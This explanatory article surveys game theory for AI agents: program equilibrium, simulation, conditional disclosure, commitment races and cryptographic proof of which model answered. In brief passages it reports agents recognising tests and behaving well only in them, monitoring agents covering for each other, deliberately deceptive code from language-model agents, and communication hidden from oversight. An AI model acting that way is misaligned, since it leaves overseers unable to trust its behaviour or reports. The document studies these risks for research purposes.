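The researchers also left open what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues have now proved that FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, so FairBot scores 5 and CUPOD scores 0. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code turns it into CUPOD, so in a proof system that treats the two words alike, the programs must take opposite actions. FairBot can't be exploited, so it must be the one that defects. Duclaux and colleagues checked the proof by computer as part of a formalisation of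 about 159,000 lines, most of which Claude models wrote.

They also corrected an answer that Critch and colleagues had labelled "easy". It concerns a program designed to avoid exploitation, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's defection. Critch and colleagues expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates. But since that opponent never defects, the implication holds only if the first program does not cooperate. The first program is therefore searching for a proof of its own defection. By Löb's theorem it finds one, so it defects and exploits the opponent.

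The outcome of some pairings is still unknown. A program may cooperate only because its search for a proof failed. For FairBot to cooperate with it, FairBot must prove that the search failed, and that proof can be longer than the search allowed for. Whether the proof fits within FairBot's limit depends on an open question in logic. If specialists need a computer-checked proof to predict what two ten-line programs will do, a firm that publishes its agent's code can't be sure what that code commits it to.

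### Paying for a simulation

Reading or running another agent takes money and time, and often only one side can do it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who could hand her $100,000 in savings to an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant is honest, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If Bobble has told it to steal, Bobble takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Alice declines the deal if she has no way to check whether the assistant is honest.

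Suppose that Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant and learn what it will do. If she always paid, Bobble would always be honest, and she could save the fee by trusting it blindly. But if she always trusted it blindly, Bobble would steal. In the equilibrium where they do business, Alice chooses randomly between simulating and trusting blindly, and Bobble chooses randomly between being honest and stealing.

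Bobble gets $25,000 by being honest, or $150,000 by stealing, but stealing works only if Alice hasn't checked. Honesty and stealing pay Bobble equally on average if Alice skips the check one time in six. The check saves Alice $100,000 whenever Bobble would have stolen, so she breaks even on its $7,000 price if Bobble steals 7% of the time. At these rates, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

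If the price of the check falls to $1,000, Bobble steals only 1% of the time. Alice still checks five times in six, because that rate depends only on what Bobble stands to gain. Cheaper verification therefore reduces fraud without making checks more frequent. If the check costs more than $20,000, Alice is better off walking away. She may also walk away when the check is cheap, because there is still an equilibrium in which Bobble plans to steal and Alice refuses to deal.

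Bobble therefore has good reason to let Alice simulate its assistant. More generally, Kovařík and colleagues proved that if distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to a deal, easy enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. When there are other obstacles, simulation can hurt both. In one of their examples, two people can start a profitable business together, after which one chooses a password to protect her share. If the other can simulate her, he can learn the password and steal the money, so she never enters the partnership. In a constant-sum game, simulation can only help the player who does the simulating.

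### Simulations within simulations

Both agents can also watch the same simulation of their own encounter before they act. A single simulation doesn't help them, because agents that have watched it know they are the real ones. Nobody will react to what they do next, so they defect.

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on. At each level, there is a fixed probability r that the device does not run a deeper simulation. An agent about to act can't tell whether it is real or is being watched by agents one level up. The probability that it is real is r.

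Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection in any simulation. An agent that defects gets 5 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above it see the defection and defect too, so the real agents get 1. If r is the probability that it is real, it therefore expects 5r + 1(1 − r), or 1 + 4r. That is at most the 3 it would get by cooperating if r is at most 1/2, the same condition required for Oesterheld's program to deter constant defection.

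Kovarik and colleagues proved that this arrangement is equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly with no fixed end, with the deepest simulation as the first round. It therefore has its own folk theorem, so its possible equilibria include unfair outcomes and outcomes worse than the original equilibrium. The researchers expect agents to use such a device only if everyone involved hopes to gain, because an agent has to make itself available for simulation.

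The method depends on agents being unable to tell whether they are in a simulation, which is easy to arrange in simple cases. For example, Alice and Bob might each be willing to give to a charity if the other does. Each gives a trusted third party a program that reads a list of earlier donations and returns an amount, and the third party runs the nested simulations. Each program receives only numbers, so it cannot tell whether it is in a simulation. If the agents had to donate through their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need a convincing replica of the bank.

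### When agents see only part of each other

Firms will seldom show each other everything. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. If each agent can change what it does without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes without randomisation are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. An agent that others can only test from outside can do this if it recognises the tests, by behaving well in them and defecting everywhere else.

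Duclaux and colleagues used the same eight programs and found that cooperation appeared suddenly as the programs got more information. They varied how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity they removed, and how sure a program had to be that its opponent was a suitable partner before it cooperated. When a program had to be 80% sure and the information concerned the opponent's behaviour, all populations defected with 47% of the uncertainty removed, and all cooperated fully with 48% removed. When a program only had to be 50% sure, removing 14% was enough. Programs that had to be certain needed full transparency. The exact figures depend on the eight programs, but they suggest that an agent may not have to reveal all its code to earn cooperation.

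Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a danger. If developers use AI agents to monitor one another, agents that can read each other may also find it easier to cover for each other.

### Language models that write and read programs

The theorems are about programs of a few lines. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can play such games. They first gave 12 models the code of 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

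The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names from the code, and 84% of the time after they replaced every name with a random string. So it relied mostly on the code's logic rather than on the names. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may read code better.

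An accuracy of 88% could be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose the manufacturer's agent cooperates with any program it judges cooperative, and is wrong 12% of the time about cooperative and uncooperative programs alike. A supplier then gets an average of 3 × 0.88, or 2.64, by submitting a cooperative program, and 5 × 0.12 + 1 × 0.88, or 1.48, by submitting a defecting one. Cooperating remains the better choice until the error rate reaches 2/7, or about 29%. A dishonest supplier, though, would look for a program that the agent is especially likely to misjudge, and the strategies in the benchmark were not written to deceive a language model.

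In the main experiment, pairs of Kimi-K2 agents wrote programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds and could read its opponent's code while running. The agents then saw each other's code and results and wrote new programs, for ten generations in all. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid. Each player in the Coin Game has a colour and loses points when the other takes a coin of that colour.

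Agents of every type earned the most against cooperative agents, but exploited them only moderately. Only the deceptive agents often wrote code designed to mislead, and they didn't do much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against whatever their opponent had tried in the previous generation.

The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first generation and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, until most were variants of tit for tat. The agents could study the opponent's previous program between generations, and their programs could respond to its moves during the ten rounds, so reading its current code added little. This makes the experiment weak evidence for program equilibrium, because agents may cooperate in repeated games even when the code is hidden. The main experiments did not include a hidden-code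 condition or a game in which the programs acted only once.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to calculate which type of agent would spread in a large population. In the Coin Game, the pure payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Readable code therefore didn't guarantee that honest agents would win.

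The agents in this experiment exposed only the programs they wrote. This may be the most practical way to apply the theory to language models. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, prompt and sampling settings, and nobody can currently prove how a large neural network will behave in every situation. But a model can write a short program that makes the decisions in a particular deal, and the other side can analyse that program. Such a program could also decide whether to disclose information, rather than whether to make a delivery, based on what the other side is bound to do.

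Such a program shows how the agent will act in this deal but not what goal it is pursuing, and that goal will matter if something happens that the program doesn't cover. The other side must also know that the program it has read is the one that will run. Kovařík and colleagues warn that a firm could hand over fake code or change the code afterwards. Code can also reveal more than a promise would. For example, a supplier that publishes its agent's bargaining program may reveal the lowest price it would accept.

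## When would an agent rather keep its information or intentions hidden?

A supplier that reveals the lowest price it would accept will probably get that price. An agent can therefore do better by keeping quiet, even when it has a free and perfect proof of a true claim. But if both sides keep quiet about what a deal is worth to them, they will miss some deals that would have benefited both.

### Deals lost to secrecy

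Suppose a part is worth *b* to the manufacturer and costs the supplier *s* to make. Each number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each firm knows only its own. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a simple way for them to bargain. Each firm submits a sealed offer. If the manufacturer bids more than the supplier asks, they trade at the price halfway between the two offers. Otherwise they don't trade.

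In this game, neither firm offers its true number. Suppose the supplier asks for 2s/3 + 1/4, so its asks are spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. If the manufacturer raises its bid *p* slightly, it wins a few more trades, each worth about b − p to it. But it also pays half of the increase on every trade it would have won anyway. At the best bid, these two effects cancel out:

b − p = (p − 1/4)/2

This gives a bid of 2b/3 + 1/12. The same reasoning for the supplier leads back to an ask of 2s/3 + 1/4, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. The bid exceeds the ask only if b − s is more than 1/4.

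A manufacturer with a value of 0.8 therefore bids 0.617, and a supplier with a cost of 0.6 asks for 0.65. They don't trade, although a price of 0.7 would have given each of them a gain of 0.1.

*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) reports that these strategies capture 84% of the possible gains from trade, and that no other voluntary, unsubsidized procedure can do better on average when neither side can prove anything. Out of every 32 encounters, on average, a worthwhile deal succeeds in 9 and fails in 7. After a failure, each firm can work out the other's number from its offer, so both know they have missed a deal. In equilibrium they must still walk away, because they would have made different offers if they had expected a second chance.

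Secrecy does less harm in some other settings. If both firms know that the cost is never above 0.4 and the value never below 0.5, they can always trade at 0.45 without revealing anything. Competition also reduces the harm. Ausubel and colleagues note that in a market with *m* buyers and *m* sellers, the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m². Proof of values is therefore most useful when two firms can trade only with each other and aren't sure that a deal is worthwhile.

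### Being the only one to prove

Suppose a manufacturer values a good at 0.8 and a supplier can provide it at a cost of 0.6. If both firms could prove these numbers, they could make a deal that would otherwise fail. But if only the manufacturer proves its value and the supplier then names a final price, the supplier can charge 0.8, which leaves the manufacturer with no gain.

The table compares this with two alternatives. In the last column, both firms prove their numbers and have agreed in advance to split the gain equally.

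| Value to the manufacturer | Its expected gain from sealed offers | Its gain if only it proves its value | Its expected gain if both prove and split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.25 |

Suspicion of silence causes unraveling when suppliers can prove their quality, but it doesn't give the manufacturer a reason to disclose its value here. Even if the supplier assumes that a silent manufacturer has a value of 1 and charges 1, the manufacturer gets nothing whether it discloses or stays silent. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies receivers that use what they learn to leave the sender with no surplus. It finds that in some equilibria a sender is worse off than if it had no evidence to show.

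The last column shows that a manufacturer with a value above about 0.85 prefers sealed offers even to a fair exchange of proofs, because sealed offers let it pass for a less eager buyer. Before the firms learn their numbers, however, both should favor the exchange, because it raises each firm's average gain from 0.070 to 0.083.

Since one-sided disclosure harms the side that discloses, developers have reason to build agents that can keep a secret. *Loyal Agents* (2026) uses a simulated opponent to train language-model agents to do this. The opponent searches each of the agent's replies for private information it could use against the agent's principal.

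### Why countries fight

War is costly, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon argued that rational states may still go to war because they cannot commit to the settlement, or because they gain by misrepresenting private information, such as their military strength.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which even the ability to prove everything doesn't prevent war. For illustration, suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 1, and fighting would cost each of them 0.1. Country 2 wins a war 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% of the time if it is weak. Country 1 thinks there is an 80% chance that Country 2 is weak. Country 1 makes one offer, and they fight if Country 2 refuses.

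A weak Country 2 expects 0.2 from war, so it accepts an offer of 0.2. A strong one rejects anything below 0.6. Country 1 could guarantee peace by offering 0.6, but it would keep only 0.4. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when Country 2 is weak and gets 0.2 from war when Country 2 is strong, which averages 0.68. Country 1 therefore offers 0.2, and a strong Country 2 fights.

A strong Country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but its payoff would then be only 0.6, the same as it expects from fighting. The inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Without that knowledge, Country 1 wouldn't risk a sneak attack, because the loss from a wrong guess would be too great. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out.

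### Selling an idea

The economist Kenneth Arrow described a similar problem for inventors. A buyer won't pay for an idea before seeing it, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models this situation. Suppose the supplier has invented a hardening process that is worth 100 if the manufacturer invests in it and 40 if the supplier develops it alone. The manufacturer can use whatever it sees without paying, so the supplier shows it nothing and earns 40, and the other 60 is lost.

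Patents and confidentiality agreements help only if the inventor can detect misuse, prove it and afford to sue. Stephenson and colleagues cite a 2009 study of 1,600 start-ups, which found that many relationships with investors never form, possibly because founders fear imitation.

The supplier could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But the buyer has to know which statements to ask about. In an example from Stephenson and colleagues, a buyer receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little gasoline, expects a forklift, and gets an elephant. Even a narrow proof can reveal too much, because rivals may gain a great deal from learning that something is possible.

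### Disclosure with conditions attached

Country 2 would open its bases if Country 1 were already bound to leave the weak point alone and to give a strong opponent, say, 0.7. Both would then get 0.1 more than they would by fighting. DiGiovanni and Clifton call this *conditional disclosure*, in which an agent reveals its information only if the other agent is bound to respond in an agreed way.

In their model, each agent submits a device that works like the programs in a program equilibrium but can also disclose the agent's private information. It does so only if the other agent has submitted the agreed device. Otherwise it punishes the other agent and keeps the information secret, since Country 1 could attack the weak point if it knew the location.

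DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every agent, whatever its private information, at least the payoff it would expect under the punishment. Such outcomes include ones that waste no gains from trade. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies that agents that can only talk can't in general achieve those.

In the bargaining example, a firm punishes the other by refusing to trade, which leaves the other with 0. An agreement to disclose and split the gain is therefore an equilibrium, even when the manufacturer's value is 1. A manufacturer with that value would opt out only if it expected the supplier to go back to sealed offers, and opting out might suggest that its value is high. An agreement that gives the supplier 90% of the gain is also an equilibrium.

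The theorem requires that

- the agents start with the same beliefs about what private information each might have,
- an agent can withhold its information but can't fake it,
- the devices can respond to one another, and
- the agents share a source of random numbers that they trust.

DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that neither human institutions nor AI systems of the time had the transparency and ability to commit that the result requires, and offered it as an ideal to work toward. They also adapted Oesterheld's simulation program to disclosure. The adapted program occasionally discloses without checking, so an agent that cheats can gain a little. If the program does this 1% of the time, the gain is at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

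DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents put copies of themselves into a secure box to keep shared code from revealing their secrets. The copies read each other's code and report only what their devices have agreed to release. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

### NDAI agreements

Stephenson and colleagues apply this idea to selling an invention. In their *NDAI agreement*, named after the non-disclosure agreement, both firms' agents run inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that can report which program it is running.

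1. The manufacturer gives its agent a maximum budget, and the supplier gives its agent the invention.
2. The supplier's agent shows the other agent the invention, and they bargain over a price.
3. If both accept, the environment releases the invention to the manufacturer and the payment to the supplier.
4. If either refuses, the environment deletes the whole session.

The manufacturer can't get the hardening process without paying for it, so the supplier loses nothing by letting its agent disclose the whole process. If the agents split the gain of 60 equally, the price is 70 and each firm gains 30. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure and a sale are the only equilibrium outcome if the agents serve their principals perfectly and the hardware is secure enough for the value of the secret.

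To protect a more valuable secret, the firms can divide it among several hardware providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. Suppose each has a chance *p* of getting caught, and getting caught costs a provider *C*. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the secret is safe up to a value of

kC × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ

With three colluders, a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of $10 million, the limit is $210 million if detecting one colluder exposes them all. But the inequality from which the paper derives the formula seems to assume that a theft fails only if all three are caught, which would put the limit at about $4.3 million. The protection therefore depends heavily on how detection works. Above the limit, the supplier should reveal only part of the invention.

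The agents can also make mistakes, but the budget limits how much the manufacturer's agent can overpay, and the supplier's agent can reject an offer that is too low. In one example, where prices are meant to be 60% of the invention's value, the manufacturer profits on average until the errors reach 0.6 with a budget, compared with 0.4 without one. These are large errors, since values in this model run from 0 to 1.

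The manufacturer can also use its agent's budget to push the price down. If the budget is only 45, the supplier's agent can't get 70 and may settle for 45, which is still more than the 40 the supplier could earn alone. If the supplier could earn 50 alone, the manufacturer would lose the deal. Stephenson and colleagues reply that the supplier could respond by revealing less of the invention, or insist on seeing the budget first.

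### Do language models use the protection?

An NDAI agreement creates value only if the supplier's agent believes it is safe to talk. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this by having ten models reply to an investor's question about an invention, in 2,000 runs covering ten inventions. They varied the information each model had about its surroundings, and another model scored how much each reply revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

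| What the model was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| No protected environment | 0.30 |
| Protected environment, no way to check | 0.45 |
| Protected environment, check passed | 0.47 |
| Protected environment, check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less when the check failed. When it passed, seven revealed more than they had after the unsupported claim alone, and three revealed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. On average, the models responded much more to the claim itself, which a fraudster could also make, than to the evidence for it.

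According to the theory, an agent in a protected environment should disclose everything, but the models disclosed less than half of that on average. The experiment scored only a single reply, so some of the models may have been saving details for later in the negotiation. In an earlier study, Bottazzi and Park had language models negotiate under similar protection in the board game Diplomacy. They expected more alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones.

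### Looking and then forgetting

Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, study what agents could do if they could forget on purpose. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories. Whoever takes the pill remembers taking it, and everyone else can see that they took it.

The pill would solve Arrow's problem. The buyer pays in advance through an intermediary and then inspects the secret. A buyer who doesn't want the secret takes the pill and gets a refund. A buyer who keeps it can require the seller to take the pill, so that the seller can't sell the secret again. Two countries could likewise let each other's generals inspect their bases, settle the dispute, and have the generals forget what they saw. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), which sets out the British agency's research program, gives the everyday example of a borrower who shows a lender a complete financial history, knowing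 it will be gone once the lender has decided.

Forgetting information can also take the place of a promise not to use it. Suppose a shop sells something to the same customer on two consecutive days, and the customer's value for it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A shop that remembers the first day will raise its price for a customer who bought. Customers expect this, so in equilibrium the shop charges 0.3 on the first day and only customers with a value of at least 0.6 buy. On the second day, it charges those customers 0.6 and everyone else 0.3. It earns an average of 0.45 per customer over the two days. A shop that visibly forgets its customers overnight charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.50.

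This benefits the shop, and Schlegel and Sun present it as a benefit of forgetting. But the customers lose more than the shop gains, as their average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25.

Real agents may find it hard to forget. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) points out that deleting the original record isn't enough, because what an agent reads ends up in its summaries, plans, stored memories and cached computations. The paper proposes a strict test that requires the agent to behave exactly like a twin that never saw the information. It would be easier to send a fresh copy of the agent to inspect the secret, let out only its verdict and delete the copy. Even the verdict can reveal something, as when an oil company's offer to buy a house suggests that there is oil under it.

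### Would very capable AIs avoid conflict?

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human capabilities or better. The essay is part of a 2022 series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* Clifton calls a conflict costly if another outcome would have been better for every agent involved.

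AGIs could avoid many such conflicts. They could let others inspect copies of them to learn what they know and what they have committed to. They could also make a treaty binding by building a new AI whose goal is to carry it out. Clifton gives three reasons why this might fail:

- Early on, an agent that takes the time to build a more transparent successor may fall dangerously behind its rivals.
- AIs may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another or redesign themselves.
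- Some agents may be too complex to check. The only way to find out how willing they are to fight might be to run expensive simulations, and it may be hard to verify that they have disclosed everything.

Some agents may also mind conflict less than others. A spiteful agent counts its opponent's losses as a gain, which leaves fewer settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Clifton thinks agents that don't mind conflict at all are unlikely, but warns that training could produce milder forms of spite if it rewards an AI for beating its opponents rather than for its own score.

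The essay also argues that if agents don't disclose conditionally, they must be unable to, because an efficient equilibrium always exists for agents that can. This follows only if agents reach that equilibrium, and they might not, because everyone keeping their secrets and refusing to deal is also an equilibrium.

There is less reason for optimism when one side is human, because a person can't send a copy into a secure box. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that failures of information and commitment are especially likely between humans and AGI. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and AI systems are hard to interpret. The balance of power could also shift quickly, which makes it hard for either side to offer a bargain the other can rely on.

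### When credible commitments do harm

Commitments can also cause conflict. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses. Collins describes in *Strategic moves and commitment* how a driver can win by removing the steering wheel. This works only if the other driver sees it happen and the wheel can't be put back on.

Bargaining agents can do much the same. Suppose parts are worth 100 to a manufacturer and cost the supplier 60. Without commitments, they agree on a price of 80 and gain 20 each. But the supplier can commit to accepting no less than 95, and the manufacturer can commit to paying no more than 65. The supplier's gain comes first in each cell.

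| | Manufacturer commits | Manufacturer stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier commits** | 0, 0 | 35, 5 |
| **Supplier stays flexible** | 5, 35 | 20, 20 |

If they must decide at the same time, in one equilibrium each commits with probability 3/4. Each then gains 8.75 on average, and the deal fails 56% of the time because both have committed. They would both be better off if neither could commit.

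If one of them visibly commits first, it gains 35. Both therefore have a reason to hurry, and may commit before they know much about each other. Researchers call this a *commitment race*. Better verification doesn't remove the problem, because agents may still have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

Credible commitments also make threats more effective. Suppose an agent demands 10 from a firm and threatens to destroy data worth 50 to the firm, which the agent would spend 5 to do. Without proof of commitment, the firm can ignore the threat, because the agent would gain nothing by carrying it out. If the agent can prove that it is bound to do so, the firm is better off paying. Now suppose a fifth of firms refuse on principle. The agent still makes 7 per threat on average, so it keeps making threats and destroys the data of every firm that refuses. The firms it threatens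 lose 18 on average.

For this reason, Clifton warns that small improvements in credibility could make conflict worse, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would prevent it. The cited evidence is internal modeling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Clifton worked, so outsiders can't easily assess it.

Weaker agents may have good reason to hide their code. A blackmailer has reason to threaten a firm whose code shows it would pay, but not one whose code shows it never would. Firms that would pay therefore benefit from hiding their code, at least until so many of the firms that would refuse have published theirs that hiding it suggests a firm would pay. A large buyer could also refuse to deal with suppliers unless they reveal their code, then offer each one the lowest price that supplier would accept.

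A deal can also harm people outside it, particularly if agents use their new abilities to collude. ARIA lists communication hidden from oversight as one of those abilities.

### Limiting the damage

Agents can add a fallback to their commitments. For example, the supplier and manufacturer could each commit to a demand but add that they will trade at 80 if the demands clash, so that they then gain 20 each instead of nothing. Clifton suggests several layers of fallbacks, each applying if the one before it fails. The firms should fix the fallback price in advance, because a rule such as "split the difference between our demands" would encourage them to demand more. They also have to negotiate the fallback, though this may be easier than negotiating the deal.

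Forgetting can protect victims of extortion. In an example from Schlegel and Sun, a gang kills business owners who offer it too little, to scare later victims into paying more. If all the owners visibly forget what the gang has done, it can't build a reputation, so it does better to accept small payments. If only one owner forgets, that owner gains nothing, because the gang still wants to frighten the others.

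Another proposal is to give an agent a *surrogate goal*, something harmless that it treats as if it mattered. In Clifton's example, an AI responds to a threat to simulate clouds exactly as it would to a threat against something its overseer values. In the data example, firms with such agents would pay as often as before, but when they refused, the blackmailer would simulate clouds instead of destroying the data. The firms' average loss would fall from 18 to 8. If the simulation cost the blackmailer no more than destroying the data, it would earn as much as before and have no reason to object. But it would have to believe that the agent responds to threats this way, so the firm would need to prove something about how its agent makes decisions.

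## What can cryptography and secure hardware prove about an agent?

A supplier can show the manufacturer a bargaining program that never lies and then run a different one. It can also fabricate a perfect test log. Cryptography and secure hardware make both tricks harder, but each tool backs up only a narrow claim, often weaker than the one the receiver cares about.

### Signatures and hash commitments

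An agent that signs its messages keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature for each message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message. If someone changes one digit of a signed offer, the check fails.

A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. It doesn't show whether the text is true, whether the key was stolen, or whose key it is. To link the key to a company, the manufacturer needs a certificate, which is a statement that the key belongs to that company, signed by someone the manufacturer already trusts.

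A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. In a *hash commitment*, an agent publishes a file's fingerprint and reveals the file later, so others can check that the file hasn't changed in between.

The supplier and manufacturer could use hash commitments to exchange sealed offers without an intermediary. Each adds a long random number to its offer and sends the fingerprint of the result. Once both have received the other's fingerprint, they reveal their offers and random numbers. Without the random numbers, either side could compute the fingerprint of every plausible price and see which one matches the other's.

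A hash commitment doesn't oblige an agent to do anything, even to reveal what it committed to. The supplier can see the manufacturer's offer and then refuse to reveal its own. It can also commit to many test logs and reveal only the best one.

A single fingerprint can cover a large amount of data. The supplier can hash each of a million test results, hash the fingerprints in pairs, and repeat the pairing until one fingerprint is left. To show later that a particular result was among the million, it only has to reveal that result and 20 other fingerprints. This structure is called a Merkle tree.

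### Zero-knowledge proofs

Suppose a laboratory has signed a log of measurements, but disclosing the log would reveal how the supplier hardens its parts. The supplier can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a log signed by the laboratory in which every diameter is within tolerance, without revealing the log.

Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a general way to do this in the 1980s. In their method, the supplier proves that it can color a certain map with three colors so that no two neighboring regions match:

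1. The supplier randomly swaps the colors, for example turning every red region blue and every blue one red. It sends a separate hash commitment for the color of each region.
2. The manufacturer picks a border at random.
3. The supplier reveals the colors on either side of that border, and the manufacturer checks that they differ.

They repeat this many times, with a new random swap each time. In each round, the manufacturer sees only two different random colors, which it could have made up itself, so it learns nothing about the coloring. But if the supplier doesn't have a valid coloring, at least one border must be wrong. On a map with 100 borders, the manufacturer has at least a 1% chance of finding the mistake in each round, so the chance that the supplier gets through 1,000 rounds undetected is at most about 1 in 23,000.

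The method is general because any claim that a computer can check quickly, given the right evidence, translates into a map of this kind. According to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), a skeptic who tests someone's mathematical proof this way learns nothing about it except an upper limit on its length. Current systems use much faster methods. Many also replace the receiver's random choices with values computed from a hash of the sender's messages, so the proof becomes an ordinary file that anyone can check later.

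The supplier's proof covers only the relationship between the log, the signature and the tolerance. The laboratory may have measured the wrong parts.

### Proving which model answered

A proof can also cover a computation, such as a language model producing a reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that this would be useful because users today can't check that a reply came from the advertised model. A routing service might have substituted a cheaper one, or an attacker might have altered the reply in transit.

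Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim to be proved as

y = F(W, x, r)

Here y is the reply, x is the prompt, r is the seed for the model's random choices, and W is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the weights in advance. If the provider could choose the seed, it could generate a hundred replies and send the one it liked best, with a valid proof. Solberg's system, Sable, therefore derives the seed from a random number that the client supplies.

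It is hard to prove things about ordinary language models because their arithmetic isn't exactly repeatable. The rounding depends on details such as the order in which the chip adds numbers, and one changed word can change everything after it. Sable and FlashProve, which is Anthropic's system, both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

This changes the model slightly. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token (a word or part of a word) as the original at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks, so many of the differences seem harmless. But the proof doesn't cover the original model, so the provider has to serve the whole-number version.

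The table below combines Solberg's figures with two from other 2026 papers. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured the system DeepProve on ordinary processors rather than graphics chips. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the older system zkLLM.

| System | Model | What it proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large, under 1 billion parameters | 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
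| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 93 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, since the systems ran on different hardware and prove different things. Sable covers every token of a reply, including the decision to stop. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. FlashProve also doesn't check random choices, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short. But it hides the weights, while Solberg estimates that Sable would leak a secret model after about 20,000 proofs. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public.

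Producing a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the text, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Sable's proof for a 4,096-token request still costs only 6.4 cents, so proving a negotiation with twenty such requests would cost about $1.28. That is negligible for a large order of brake discs but too much for buying a cup of coffee.

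Spot checks take less computation. In the protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the intermediate values of the computation in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals one path through them. The client checks that path in about 12 milliseconds. A provider that altered only a small part of the computation might escape the check, so the method relies on deterrence. If cheating saves the provider 1 cent per reply and getting caught costs it $100, a 1 in 10,000 chance of detection is enough.

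Researchers are also working on proofs of how a model's weights were produced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proof of training for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The work that the proof covers took 16 to 131 seconds in a 512-token test, excluding the time to commit to the weights.

### Attestation by secure hardware

A trusted execution environment can give similar assurances without a mathematical proof of the computation. The processor encrypts the environment's memory, so even the machine's operating system can't read it. Before the manufacturer's agent trusts a program in such an environment, the two sides go through a process called *remote attestation*:

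1. The manufacturer's agent sends a fresh random number, so that the supplier can't reuse an old report.
2. The processor reports the fingerprint of the software that it loaded, together with the random number.
3. It signs the report with a key that the chip's maker has certified.
4. The manufacturer's agent checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it has read.

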